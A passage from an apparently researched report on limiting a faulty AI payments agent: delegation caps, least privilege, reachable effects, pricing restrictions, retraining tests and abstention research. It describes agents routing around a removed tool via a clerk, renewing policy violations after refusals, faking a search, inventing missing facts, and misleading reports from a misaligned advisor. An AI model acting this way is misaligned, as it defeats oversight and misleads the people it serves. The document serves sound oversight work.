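One proposal is to build the shield from a log of past behaviour instead. The operator starts by permitting only the safest actions, then adds recorded choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. The order matters because an early addition can raise the risk enough to rule out a more valuable one later. The calculation requires knowing how likely each response from the environment is, but not how likely the agent is to choose each action.

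### Delegating to an agent that errs

Some faults are a matter of degree. Suppose an agent always pays customers $10 too much in refunds, and the correct refund is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Economists study this kind of problem as delegation, in which a principal (here the company) cannot correct the agent's bias or observe what the agent observes, but can choose which decisions to permit. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes the standard model, which Bengt Holmström published in 1984. In that model, the principal's loss is the square of the difference between the agent's decision and the right one, and the best rule is a cap on the agent's decision, which here means a maximum refund.

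Measure refunds in units of $100, and let *b* be the agent's bias and *k* the cap. The agent overpays by *b* until it reaches the cap, and then pays *k*. For a cap between *b* and 1, the average loss is

*L*(*k*) = *b*²(*k* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *k*)³] / 3

The loss is lowest at *k* = 1 − *b*, so the company should cap refunds at $90. This lowers the average squared error from 100 to about 87 squared dollars. The cap helps only a little because the agent still overpays every claim below $80 by the full $10. Paying everyone $50 would raise the error to 833, because the company would make no use of what the agent knows about individual claims. With a bias of $50, the best cap is also $50, and the agent then has no discretion because it pays $50 on every claim.

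Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, allow for more general preferences and find that permitting a single unbroken range of actions is optimal when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. But classic delegation models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues is unrealistic for AI systems. After an undiagnosed failure, the operator may not know the size or direction of the next error.

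*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the principal knows how often each situation arises, and looks for the rule whose worst case is least bad. If the permitted set is fixed, the principal should leave the agent free when the bias is at most half the range, and otherwise permit only the middle action. A cap doesn't improve the worst case, because the agent still overpays small claims by its full bias.

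Choosing the permitted set at random each time does better than the best fixed rule. For an agent that overpays by $50, the best fixed rule has a worst-case squared error of 2,500. If the company instead fixes the refund at $25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise permits anything from $50 to $100, the worst-case average squared error falls to 1,875.

The best random rule always permits one default refund, about $41 in this example. It never permits refunds between that amount and about $59, but it sometimes permits a range of larger ones. Because of the gap, even an overgenerous agent gains nothing by jumping to $59 on a small claim, so it pays the default. He and colleagues prove that the rule remains optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. This case is closer to an undiagnosed failure, although the operator must still know that the agent errs towards refunding too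 much.

Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, leave the agent's preferences unknown as well, and reach a different result. When decisions lie on a single scale, allowing an unbroken range of them is always optimal by their worst-case standard. They also find that uncertainty about the agent's preferences can justify giving it more discretion, so not knowing the fault doesn't by itself justify the tightest possible limit.

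An account number is either right or wrong, so an upward bias is a poor model of the office agent's failure. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) instead limits the share of cases that an AI can influence. In its example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, and treating one who doesn't scores −1. With no further information, the doctor treats nobody and scores 0. An AI that knows more about the patients might identify exactly the 40% who need the treatment, which would raise the average score to 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI might point to the other 60%, which would lower the average to −0.6, and its report could still agree with everything the doctor already knew.

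The doctor can reduce the possible loss by giving the AI less information. Suppose 25% of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives only one attribute, which separates 1% of patients from the rest. The AI can then cause needless treatment for at most 1% of patients, but it can also do much less good. This limit depends on the doctor already having strong evidence. If half of all patients need the treatment, a false report can lead the doctor to treat either the 1% or the 99%. A company could apply the same idea by sending the agent only a small share of its invoices, though it should measure that share by value as well as by number, since one large payment can be worth more than a hundred small ones.

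### Least privilege and reachable effects

In computer security, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. To limit the damage from errors and attacks, it gives every program and user only the permissions that the task requires. The office agent, for example, needs permission to read invoices but not to delete them.

An agent's task can change with every request, so its permissions have to change too. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. They would let it only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should no longer need to write there. The operator could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from scratch. This is secure but discards information the agent could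 have used.

Checking permissions one at a time can miss harm that takes several permitted actions, so an operator needs to know what the agent can do by combining them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes each tool by the facts it requires and the facts it produces. The operator starts with the set of facts that hold at the start, adds the facts produced by any permitted tool whose required facts are all in the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the descriptions are complete, the agent cannot bring about anything outside the final set.

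The following table applies this to a payment to the wrong account. It includes the clerk because people can also carry an effect forward.

| Step | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads an invoice | An invoice | Agent has an account number |
| Agent edits the supplier register | Agent has an account number | Number is on the register |
| Agent pays | Number is on the register | Money leaves the company |
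| Agent emails the clerk | Agent has an account number | Clerk has the number |
| Clerk pays | Clerk has the number | Money leaves the company |

Removing a tool prevents an effect only if every way of causing that effect requires the tool. Without the payment tool, the agent can still email the clerk and ask for the invoice to be paid. It is quite likely to do so, because it still has the task of getting the invoice paid and emailing the clerk is an obvious next step. Removing email as well would close that route. Alternatively, the company could keep email but require the clerk to phone the supplier before paying, because the payment would then depend on confirmation that the agent cannot provide.

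The analysis is reliable only if the descriptions of the tools are accurate. According to the table, stopping the agent from reading invoices would close both routes, since each begins with an account number from an invoice. But an agent might make up an account number, as Anthropic's shop agent did when it gave customers an account that didn't exist, and both routes would then be open without an invoice. A tool that can run any program is even harder to describe, and while the agent has it, removing a narrower tool may achieve nothing.

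The set of reachable effects shows what could happen but not how likely it is. An effect that takes five unlikely steps to reach counts the same as one that takes a single click. This caution suits a defence against attackers, who look for unlikely routes, but it can lead an operator to block a lot of harmless work to prevent an accident that would almost never happen.

Iyer and Suresh Babu hide a risky tool until the agent needs it and a required authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient, is in place. Only a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, may produce that authorisation, because the protection fails if text from an incoming email can produce it. Even when the protection works, it doesn't prevent an agent from using an authorised tool with the wrong arguments. The office agent does this when it pays a genuine invoice to the wrong account, so the company also has to check the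 account number in each payment.

In a system with several agents, one agent may cause an effect through another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, represents this as a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. In either case, their combined permissions must also span enough of the organisation to exceed a threshold set by the operator. An agent's effective autonomy includes the actions of every agent that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Messages create arrows in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply.

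Suppose a second agent maintains the company's supplier register and reads notes from the invoice agent. Barring the invoice agent from editing the register would not fully protect the register, because a mistaken note could lead the second agent to make the same change. The company would have to block the notes or have the second agent confirm every change with the supplier. An arrow shows only that influence is possible, and Parisel does not claim that one agent can command another.

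These calculations are simple while permissions stay fixed, but much harder if agents can grant permissions or approve one another's requests. Parisel cites a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that deciding whether a user can ever acquire a given right is generally difficult unless the designer restricts how rights can change. An operator who wants to know what an agent can reach should therefore first remove the agent's ability to change permissions, including its own.

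## Calculating the usefulness lost and the risk that remains

A list of reachable effects helps an operator find restrictions that would work, but it doesn't show whether they are worth imposing. Before the company takes away its office agent's payment tool, it needs to know what the wrong payments cost, how much useful work would stop, and whether retraining would be cheaper.

### Pricing a restriction

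Suppose the agent makes 2,000 payments a month. Six go to the wrong account, and the company loses $5,000 on each, or $30,000 a month. The company can calculate in five steps what removing the tool would cost.

1. List the legitimate tasks that used the tool. Logs are a better source than memory, because staff tend to forget occasional uses such as refunds.
2. Price what happens to each task, which may disappear, wait, or pass to a person. Here clerks take over all 2,000 payments, which costs $12,000 in staff time, or $6 a payment.
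3. Estimate the harm that the tool would have caused, here $30,000.
4. Subtract substitution. The agent can still email wrong bank details to a clerk, and one wrong payment a month goes out that way, so the restriction prevents only $25,000 of the harm.
5. Add the cost of enforcement. Removing a tool costs next to nothing, so the example leaves this out, but a supplier register needs somebody to maintain it.

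Without the tool, the company spends $12,000 a month on staff and loses $5,000 to the remaining wrong payment. The total of $17,000 is $13,000 less than the fault costs with the tool in place. The saving depends heavily on how many wrong payments go through clerks instead. With three a month it would shrink to $3,000, and with four the restriction would cost more than the fault.

The second step needs separate figures for the tasks that depend on the tool, because an average over all tasks can hide the loss. Iyer and Suresh Babu measure an over-block rate, the share of tasks requiring a risky tool that fail because the filter withheld it. At one setting, their system completed 89% of all tasks but failed half of those that required a risky tool. At a better setting, no task failed, but the extra confirmation steps made seven language models process about 17% more text per task than under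 a filter that ignored risk.

### Why blocked actions are the wrong thing to count

The easiest number to collect is how many actions the restriction blocked. If the payment tool stays visible and the bank's software rejects every call, the log might contain 2,400 blocked payments in a month, including repeated attempts at the same invoice. Nearly all of them were correct payments that a clerk then made, so the count greatly overstates the harm prevented. It also leaves out any wrong payment that went through a clerk. If the company hides the tool from the agent, the agent makes no attempts and the count drops to zero, although the restriction prevents as much harm and loses as much useful work as before.

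Nobody sees what a blocked action would have done, so the operator has to estimate it. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe can do this for fraud by letting a small random share of suspicious payments through. In an invented example, a model flags 100,000 of a million payments, and Stripe lets 5% of those proceed. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 flagged payments, so about 80,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent and about 20,000 were legitimate. The model missed another 10,000 fraudulent payments, so it catches about 89% of all fraud.

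The sample costs money because Stripe knowingly accepts some fraud. Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with extreme scores. The office could let its agent make 100 randomly chosen payments a month, at an expected loss of $1,500.

### Measuring both quantities

Replaying past tasks takes fewer resources, and the company can do it before imposing any restriction. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out what a replay can establish. The operator applies the proposed rule to each logged task, up to the first step that the rule would have changed. If the rule changes nothing, the recorded outcome stands. If the rule would have ended the task, the operator uses a price set in advance, such as $6 for a clerk to make the payment. But if the agent could have tried something else after a refusal, the log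 doesn't show what it would have done. The operator can then either put bounds on the result or restore a copy of the system as it was at that step and let the agent continue.

Zhao and colleagues studied 7,200 logged tasks from an agent that typed commands into a computer. With no restriction, the agent broke a safety policy in about 34% of tasks. They then added a gate that refused risky commands and let the agent try again. If every refusal had ended the task, a strict gate would have cut the rate to 10.0%, but in live runs it was 16.5%. For a looser gate, the corresponding rates were 24.5% and 28.8%. Violations after refusals cancelled about a quarter of the strict gate's apparent benefit and more than two-fifths of the looser one's. Rerunning only the refused tasks from saved states gave estimates within one percentage point of both live rates.

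The log also has to record when harm occurred. If the office agent emails the wrong bank details before the bank rejects its payment, the rejection comes too late to prevent that harm. In a smaller test of a gate that ended tasks, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm stayed below 6.4% when the log recorded the harm at each step, but only below 15.9% when it did not. Replay also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the new rule. When the researchers announced the gate in the prompt, the agent abandoned more tasks than replay had predicted.

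The company could measure the restriction's effects on live work through a staged rollout, removing the tool for a random half of its suppliers and keeping it for the rest. Splitting by supplier is safer than splitting by invoice, because wrong bank details for one supplier could otherwise affect both groups. The extra staff time will be clear within weeks, since each of the 1,000 transferred payments adds to the estimate. Wrong payments are much rarer. The company should expect three a month in the group with the tool and one every two months in the other, and even the group with the tool has a 5% chance of a month with none. Managers will therefore know how much staff time the restriction takes long before they know how many wrong payments it prevents, and may be tempted to lift it too early.

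If a restriction applies to everyone at once, the operator needs a comparison group from elsewhere, because failure rates drift and make a before-and-after comparison unreliable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models often varied more during one model's period of use than between that model and the next. Suppose wrong payments fall from six to one at an office with the restriction, and from six to four at a sister office without it. The restriction then prevented about three wrong payments, not the five that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

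*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses difference-in-differences to study a real withdrawal. A US export control directive cut off every customer from Anthropic's model Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026. The study tracks how often projects accepted code changes from the model's users before its release, while it was available, during the suspension and after its return. It compares these users with developers who never used the model, and assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The estimate measures the loss relative to the best model still available, which is usually what an operator wants to know when users have a fallback.

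Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 shows how much estimates of lost output depend on the period measured. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing censorship rose. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones over four months and found that losing access reduced output by 6.4%. *Beyond Code* also reports that a 2024 paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, covering four days on each side of the ban, found no significant overall effect.

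If usefulness recovers quickly after a restriction, people may have found a safe way to do the work, or they may have regained access to what the operator wanted to block. In the second case, the regained access reduces the usefulness lost but raises the remaining risk, so the operator has to measure the two together.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) objects to taking an established tool away from a random group of engineers, partly because this would measure the effect of losing the tool and not the benefit of having it. For a restriction, that loss is what needs measuring, though the first weeks will include disruption that later fades. When models can abstain, the comparison must also hold fixed the share of questions they answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 99% accuracy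 on the 5% of questions it answers may abstain no better than one with 90% accuracy on 80% of them.

### Restriction or retraining

Suppose retraining costs $40,000 and takes two months. It removes the fault with probability *q* and otherwise changes nothing. The table compares the company's options over 12 months.

| Plan | Cost over 12 months | Cheaper than permanent restriction if |
|---|---|---|
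| Leave the tool in place | $360,000 | Never |
| Restrict permanently | $204,000 | – |
| Retrain while payments continue | $100,000 + $300,000(1 − *q*) | *q* is above about 65% |
| Restrict, retrain, then reopen | $74,000 + $300,000(1 − *q*) | *q* is above about 57% |

In the third plan, the company pays for the retraining and for two more months of wrong payments. If the retraining fails, the company then loses $30,000 a month for the remaining ten months. Restricting the agent during the retraining saves $13,000 a month for two months, so the fourth plan is $26,000 cheaper than the third whatever *q* is.

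An unknown cause lowers *q* because the developer has to guess what to train on. Suppose staff suspect one supplier's invoice template but are only 50% sure. Training on corrected examples of that template would work 90% of the time if they are right and 10% of the time if they are wrong, so *q* is 50%. The fourth plan then costs $224,000, so permanent restriction is better at $204,000. If an investigation confirmed the suspicion, *q* would rise to 90% and the fourth plan's cost would fall to $104,000. If it ruled the template out, the company would keep the restriction. These outcomes are equally likely, so the expected cost after an investigation is $154,000. The investigation is therefore worth up to $50,000, leaving aside the time it takes.

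These formulas assume that the company leaves payments open for ten months even if the fault persists, but it could close them again sooner. An unrepaired agent would make about six wrong payments in the first month, with a 0.25% chance of making none. If the company restores the restriction after that month, a failed retraining costs $257,000 in total, and the gamble is worth taking whenever *q* is above 29%. The investigation is then worth only about $17,000, because reopening payments is a cheap way to test the repair.

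Losses from the test stay small only if errors are discovered quickly. Stripe waits 60 days before using its fraud data because cardholders take time to notice and dispute a charge. If suppliers took two months to report missing payments, the company would leave a faulty agent running for three months, and the break-even point would rise to about 38%.

Rare, very large losses make reopening much less attractive. Suppose that in one month out of 500, on average, the fault would make the agent send out $10 million, and that clerks would catch a payment of that size. This adds $20,000 to the expected monthly cost of keeping the tool. Restricting, retraining and then reopening for good now beats permanent restriction only if *q* is above 74%. The company probably won't see this risk in its records, because a year of them has about a 98% chance of containing no such loss. If losing $10 million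 would bankrupt the company, the average also understates the danger. If clerks made every payment above $20,000, most of this risk would be removed and the agent could still make smaller payments.

### How many clean payments are enough

After retraining, the company needs evidence that the fault has gone. If each payment fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula:

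*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To show that the failure rate has fallen from 0.3% to below 0.03%, the company needs about 10,000 correct payments and no wrong ones, which is five months of traffic. It can gather this evidence safely by having the agent propose each payment and a clerk make it. But five more months of restriction cost $85,000, more than twice the price of the retraining.

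A well-repaired agent can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.01%, it has only a 37% chance of processing 10,000 payments without an error. One error extends the test to about 15,800 payments, which takes nearly eight months.

How much proof to demand depends on the harm a wrong decision would do. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) divides the loss from releasing an unsafe system by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If unsafe release is 100 times as harmful, the odds that the system is unsafe must fall below 1 in 100. In the office, reopening with the fault still present costs an extra $13,000 a month, while waiting needlessly costs $17,000. On ordinary losses alone, the company could reopen even if the odds that the fault remains were even.

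Suppose the chance of a ruinous payment raises the ratio to 100. If, before the test, the failure rate is equally likely to be still 0.3% or down to 0.03%, about 1,700 clean payments would meet Kaur's standard, which takes less than a month. However, an agent that retraining had only partly repaired, with a failure rate of 0.1%, would have an 18% chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the longer test.

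Knowing the trigger makes the test much shorter. Suppose the fault occurs only on invoices with a certain layout, which make up 0.6% of the total, and the agent gets half of these wrong, which accounts for the overall failure rate of 0.3%. To bring the overall rate below 0.03%, the company has to show that the agent fails on fewer than 5% of those invoices, which takes about 60 trials without a failure instead of 10,000. This smaller test is enough only if the layout is the sole trigger.

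### What can spoil a clean record

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, raises two questions about any report of zero harms: how thoroughly researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. If the company notices only half of its wrong payments, 10,000 payments with no noticed errors show that the failure rate is below 0.06%, not below 0.03%.

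Drug regulators use the 3/*n* rule for side effects that trials did not detect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies to subgroups too. If foreign suppliers send 5% of the office's invoices, the 10,000 clean payments include only 500 to them. The upper bound for that group is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is twice the failure rate that started the investigation.

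Payments to the same supplier also resemble one another, so they carry less information than independent ones. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard approximation, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten payments per supplier and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 payments carry about as much information as 5,300 independent ones.

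The company might hope to save five months by replaying 10,000 old invoices in a day. Williams and colleagues tried something similar on a larger scale. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used its failure rate to predict the rate after release. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the live system.

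The office may have the same problem, because its agent usually pays a failed invoice correctly on a second run. Before trusting a replay of the retrained agent, the company should replay the old one, which should make about 30 errors in 10,000 payments. If it makes only three, the replay reproduces a tenth of the failures, and a replay of the retrained agent without errors shows only that its error rate is below 0.3%. Kaur calls this check a positive control and finds that laboratories almost never report the result.

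Retraining may also introduce different faults, such as paying an invoice twice. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the chance that the next task will reveal a type of failure not seen before. In a simple version of their method, a tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that this chance is below 10%. The money grows by 10% after each task without a new type of failure and shrinks by 90% after each task with one. If the chance were really 10% or more, the tester could not expect to profit and would have at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 units therefore supports the claim that the chance is below 10% with 95% confidence, however often the tester checks.

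A run of 32 tasks with no new failures would be enough, but real testing usually turns up many new failures at first. Li and colleagues therefore average over bets of different sizes and starting times. In simulations using about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions and 538 types of failure, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to get the bound below 10%. Having a language model do most of the grading cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

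### Checking a block and deciding when to lift it

Verifying an outside block takes far less time, because the company doesn't have to estimate how often the agent will misbehave. Its engineers can send a forbidden payment request from the agent's account and confirm that the payment service refuses it. They should do this for every account and connection the agent has, make sure the agent can't edit the rule, and repeat the checks after each software update. Then they should check the other ways the agent could cause a forbidden payment. Some of these depend on people, such as a clerk who acts on wrong bank details, and the company can learn how often that happens only by counting actual cases.

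When a harmful task takes several steps, the remaining risk depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which an agent failed all ten test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, that number falls to 10. The calculation assumes that each step is no easier in real use than in the tests. An office agent that leaves draft entries in the supplier register keeps its progress, so if the drafts are deleted after each task, the same test results justify allowing more attempts.

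An exit condition has to fix these choices before the results come in, when nobody yet knows which standard the agent would pass. For example, the office agent could be allowed to make payments of up to $20,000 again once it has proposed the right account for 10,000 invoices in a row, with a clerk checking each proposal against bank details that the supplier has confirmed. One error would raise the required total to 15,800, and any change to the model or its software would restart the count. Clerks would keep handling larger payments until somebody has confirmed the cause, because ruling out a disastrous loss that occurs once in a million payments would take three million payments without one, or 125 years of traffic.

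The condition should also specify when to close the tool again. Two wrong payments in a month would be a reasonable trigger if the company finds errors promptly. An agent that still had the original fault would stay below that number in fewer than 2% of months, and an agent with a failure rate of 0.01% would reach it in about 2% of months. The condition also needs a named person and a review date. If the agent fails its test and nobody reviews the decision, the company will keep paying $17,000 a month for a restriction it meant to be temporary.

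## Experiments on abstention and refusal

If the office agent could pick out its own doubtful payments, the company could let it keep the payment tool and have clerks handle only those payments. Researchers have tested how well language models pick out their own doubtful outputs, mostly using questions with known answers.

### Asking a model to check its answer

One test that needs little compute is to ask the model whether its own answer is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tries this with five small open models on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge, which has hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. The model first scores each option by how probable its words are and picks the one with the highest score. A second prompt then shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct. The confidence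 score is the probability that the model replies "True" rather than "False".

Phalod compared this self-check with two scores that need no second prompt. Both add up the log-probabilities of the words in the chosen option, but only the "average" score divides the total by the option's length. The results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained most, were:

| Test | Score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage |
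|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-check | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Sum | 23.5% | 14.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Average | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-check | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Sum | 37.5% | 25.7% |

The self-check was applied to answers selected by the average score, while the sum score was applied to answers it had selected itself. Some of the sum score's advantage may therefore come from better answers rather than better abstention.

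Without abstention, the answers scored by Qwen-7B's self-check were wrong 39.8% of the time on ARC-Challenge and 47.1% of the time on TruthfulQA. For every 1,000 ARC questions, declining the 200 with the lowest scores removes about 181 errors and only 19 right answers. Declining the next 300 removes about 156 more errors, nearly twice as many as declining 300 of the remaining questions at random. For every 1,000 TruthfulQA questions, the first 200 abstentions remove about 155 errors, but the next 300 remove only about 140, compared with about 119 for 300 chosen at random from the remainder.

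Phalod suggests that a model may recognise a slip in its reasoning when it checks its answer, but still accept a fluent falsehood. If the model learned a misconception in training, that misconception will also make the wrong answer look right during the check. Phalod offers this as an interpretation, not a demonstrated mechanism, because the two tests differ in several other ways.

The self-check did harm in some models. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama scored a random wrong answer higher than a random right one about 64% of the time, so abstaining on low scores would mostly discard right answers. With a version of DeepSeek-R1 about the size of Qwen-7B, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on either test. An operator therefore has to test the check on the model it uses and the kind of error it wants to catch. The office agent usually pays a failed invoice correctly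 when staff rerun it, which suggests a slip that a second look might catch. The company could find out by running the check on its known wrong payments and a sample of correct ones. It could instead train the model to judge itself, but *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) found that some forms of this training destroyed most of a model's ability to solve the problems.

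### Questions that have no answer

All of Phalod's questions had a right answer among the options. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that a model ought to decline to answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which the researchers made by deleting the background information from ordinary maths and science problems. Models could decline in their own words, and a second language model judged whether they had, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time.

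Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from the time of GPT-4o and o1. They mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, so their results don't give an error rate at a stated coverage. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights, size made almost no difference.

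Training models to reason at length made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then made up the missing information and gave a definite answer. When the researchers raised one of these models' reasoning limit from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed the same or fell. They suspect that the training rewards definite answers. Results for o1 were mixed. A system prompt describing when to decline raised abstention in both kinds of model without causing many needless refusals, so an operator can recover some of the loss without retraining.

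The effect of reasoning also appears in newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction, using 6,069 such pairs. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort lowered the abstention rate, and model size again had little effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, at 39.0%, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, at 9.2%. Models abstained mostly when the instruction named an object that was not there, and seldom when the instruction could refer to several objects.

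*AbstentionBench* describes cases where a model expresses doubt in its reasoning but not in its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models also represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. An operator with access to the model's internals might therefore get a better signal from them than from the model's answer.

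### Stopping partway through an answer

The method of Davidov and colleagues lets a model abandon an answer midway, using a network that estimates the chance of success. To train this network, they had two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, attempt maths problems and marked each attempt right or wrong. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

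On the school questions, both models were wrong 12–13% of the time without abstention. Error fell to about 8% at 90% coverage and 1% at 10% coverage. The competition problems show a larger benefit:

| Model | Error without abstention | Error at 10% coverage, stopping at any point | Error at 10% coverage, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57% | 9% | 25% |
| Phi-3-mini | 84% | 36% | 66% |

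The alternative methods applied their abstention test either before the model began answering or after a fixed number of tokens. One relied on the model's own prediction of whether it could answer the question correctly, and often did no better than answering every question. A model has little information before it starts, whereas Phalod's self-check examines a finished answer.

Low coverage withholds many correct answers. Without abstention, Qwen would solve about 430 of 1,000 competition problems. At 10% coverage, it would answer only 100, getting 91 right and 9 wrong, so the user would lose about 339 correct solutions to avoid about 561 errors.

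A network trained on one set of problems worked nearly as well on the other, so an operator may not need marked examples from the exact task, although both sets were maths. Davidov and colleagues also trained a network to predict toxic replies, and at 70% coverage none remained.

### Who bears the remaining errors

Abstention can help some groups far less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) showed this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, using classifiers that predate today's language models. Each dataset contained a misleading cue. In the X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube, so a classifier could learn to look for the tube. It would then miss patients with fluid and no tube, who are the most likely to be untreated.

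Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, having the classifier answer only half the examples instead of all of them cut the error rate from 23% to 5% for the second-worst group, but only from 35% to 25% for the worst group. The gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In a test of recognising hair colour, the worst group's error rate rose as the classifier abstained more, because it was more confident in its wrong answers for that group than in its right ones.

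Jones and colleagues got better results by training classifiers with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. These classifiers had similar accuracy across groups without abstaining, and abstaining improved accuracy in every group. Group DRO retrains the model rather than restricting it, and it requires a group label for each training example.

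Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested the same remedy, group DRO, on a small language model that flags toxic comments. After this training, the error rate rose rather than fell as the model abstained more. Surana attributes this to confidence scores that no longer tracked correctness. The result comes from one model on one dataset, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding, but an operator can't assume that abstention will still work after group DRO.

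With ordinary training, abstention in Surana's test worked well on average, reducing the error rate from 5.35% at full coverage to 0.75% at 70% coverage. At full coverage, the error rate for comments that mention white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than for comments that mention no identity group, and it was still 11.4 points higher at 70% coverage. These figures are rough because only 276 comments mentioned white people. For comments that mention women, the gap fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. The model made the remaining errors with high confidence, as with the fault in the earlier example of 1,000 questions.

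Separate thresholds for each group can remove this kind of disparity, at a price. In the tests by Salem and colleagues, which grouped science questions by difficulty, the aim was to keep the error rate below 10%:

| Model | One threshold: coverage | One threshold: error | Tree of thresholds: coverage | Tree of thresholds: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
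| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

For every 1,000 questions, the tree of thresholds prevents about 51 of Qwen's errors and withholds about 320 of its correct answers. The resulting error rate is far below the 10% limit the researchers set, so much of the lost coverage comes from guaranteeing that limit for every group at once. A simpler method, with one independent threshold per difficulty level, also kept Qwen and Llama within the limit when hard questions became more common, but it doesn't guarantee that all groups meet the limit together.

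Models can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will answer. At 80% coverage, the models abstained on 19–22% of cases for each gender, but on 15–18% for pupils in years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in years 9 to 11. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. Equal coverage is not always desirable. If a model's predictions for older pupils are less reliable, abstaining on them more often protects those pupils from errors.

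### Declining too often

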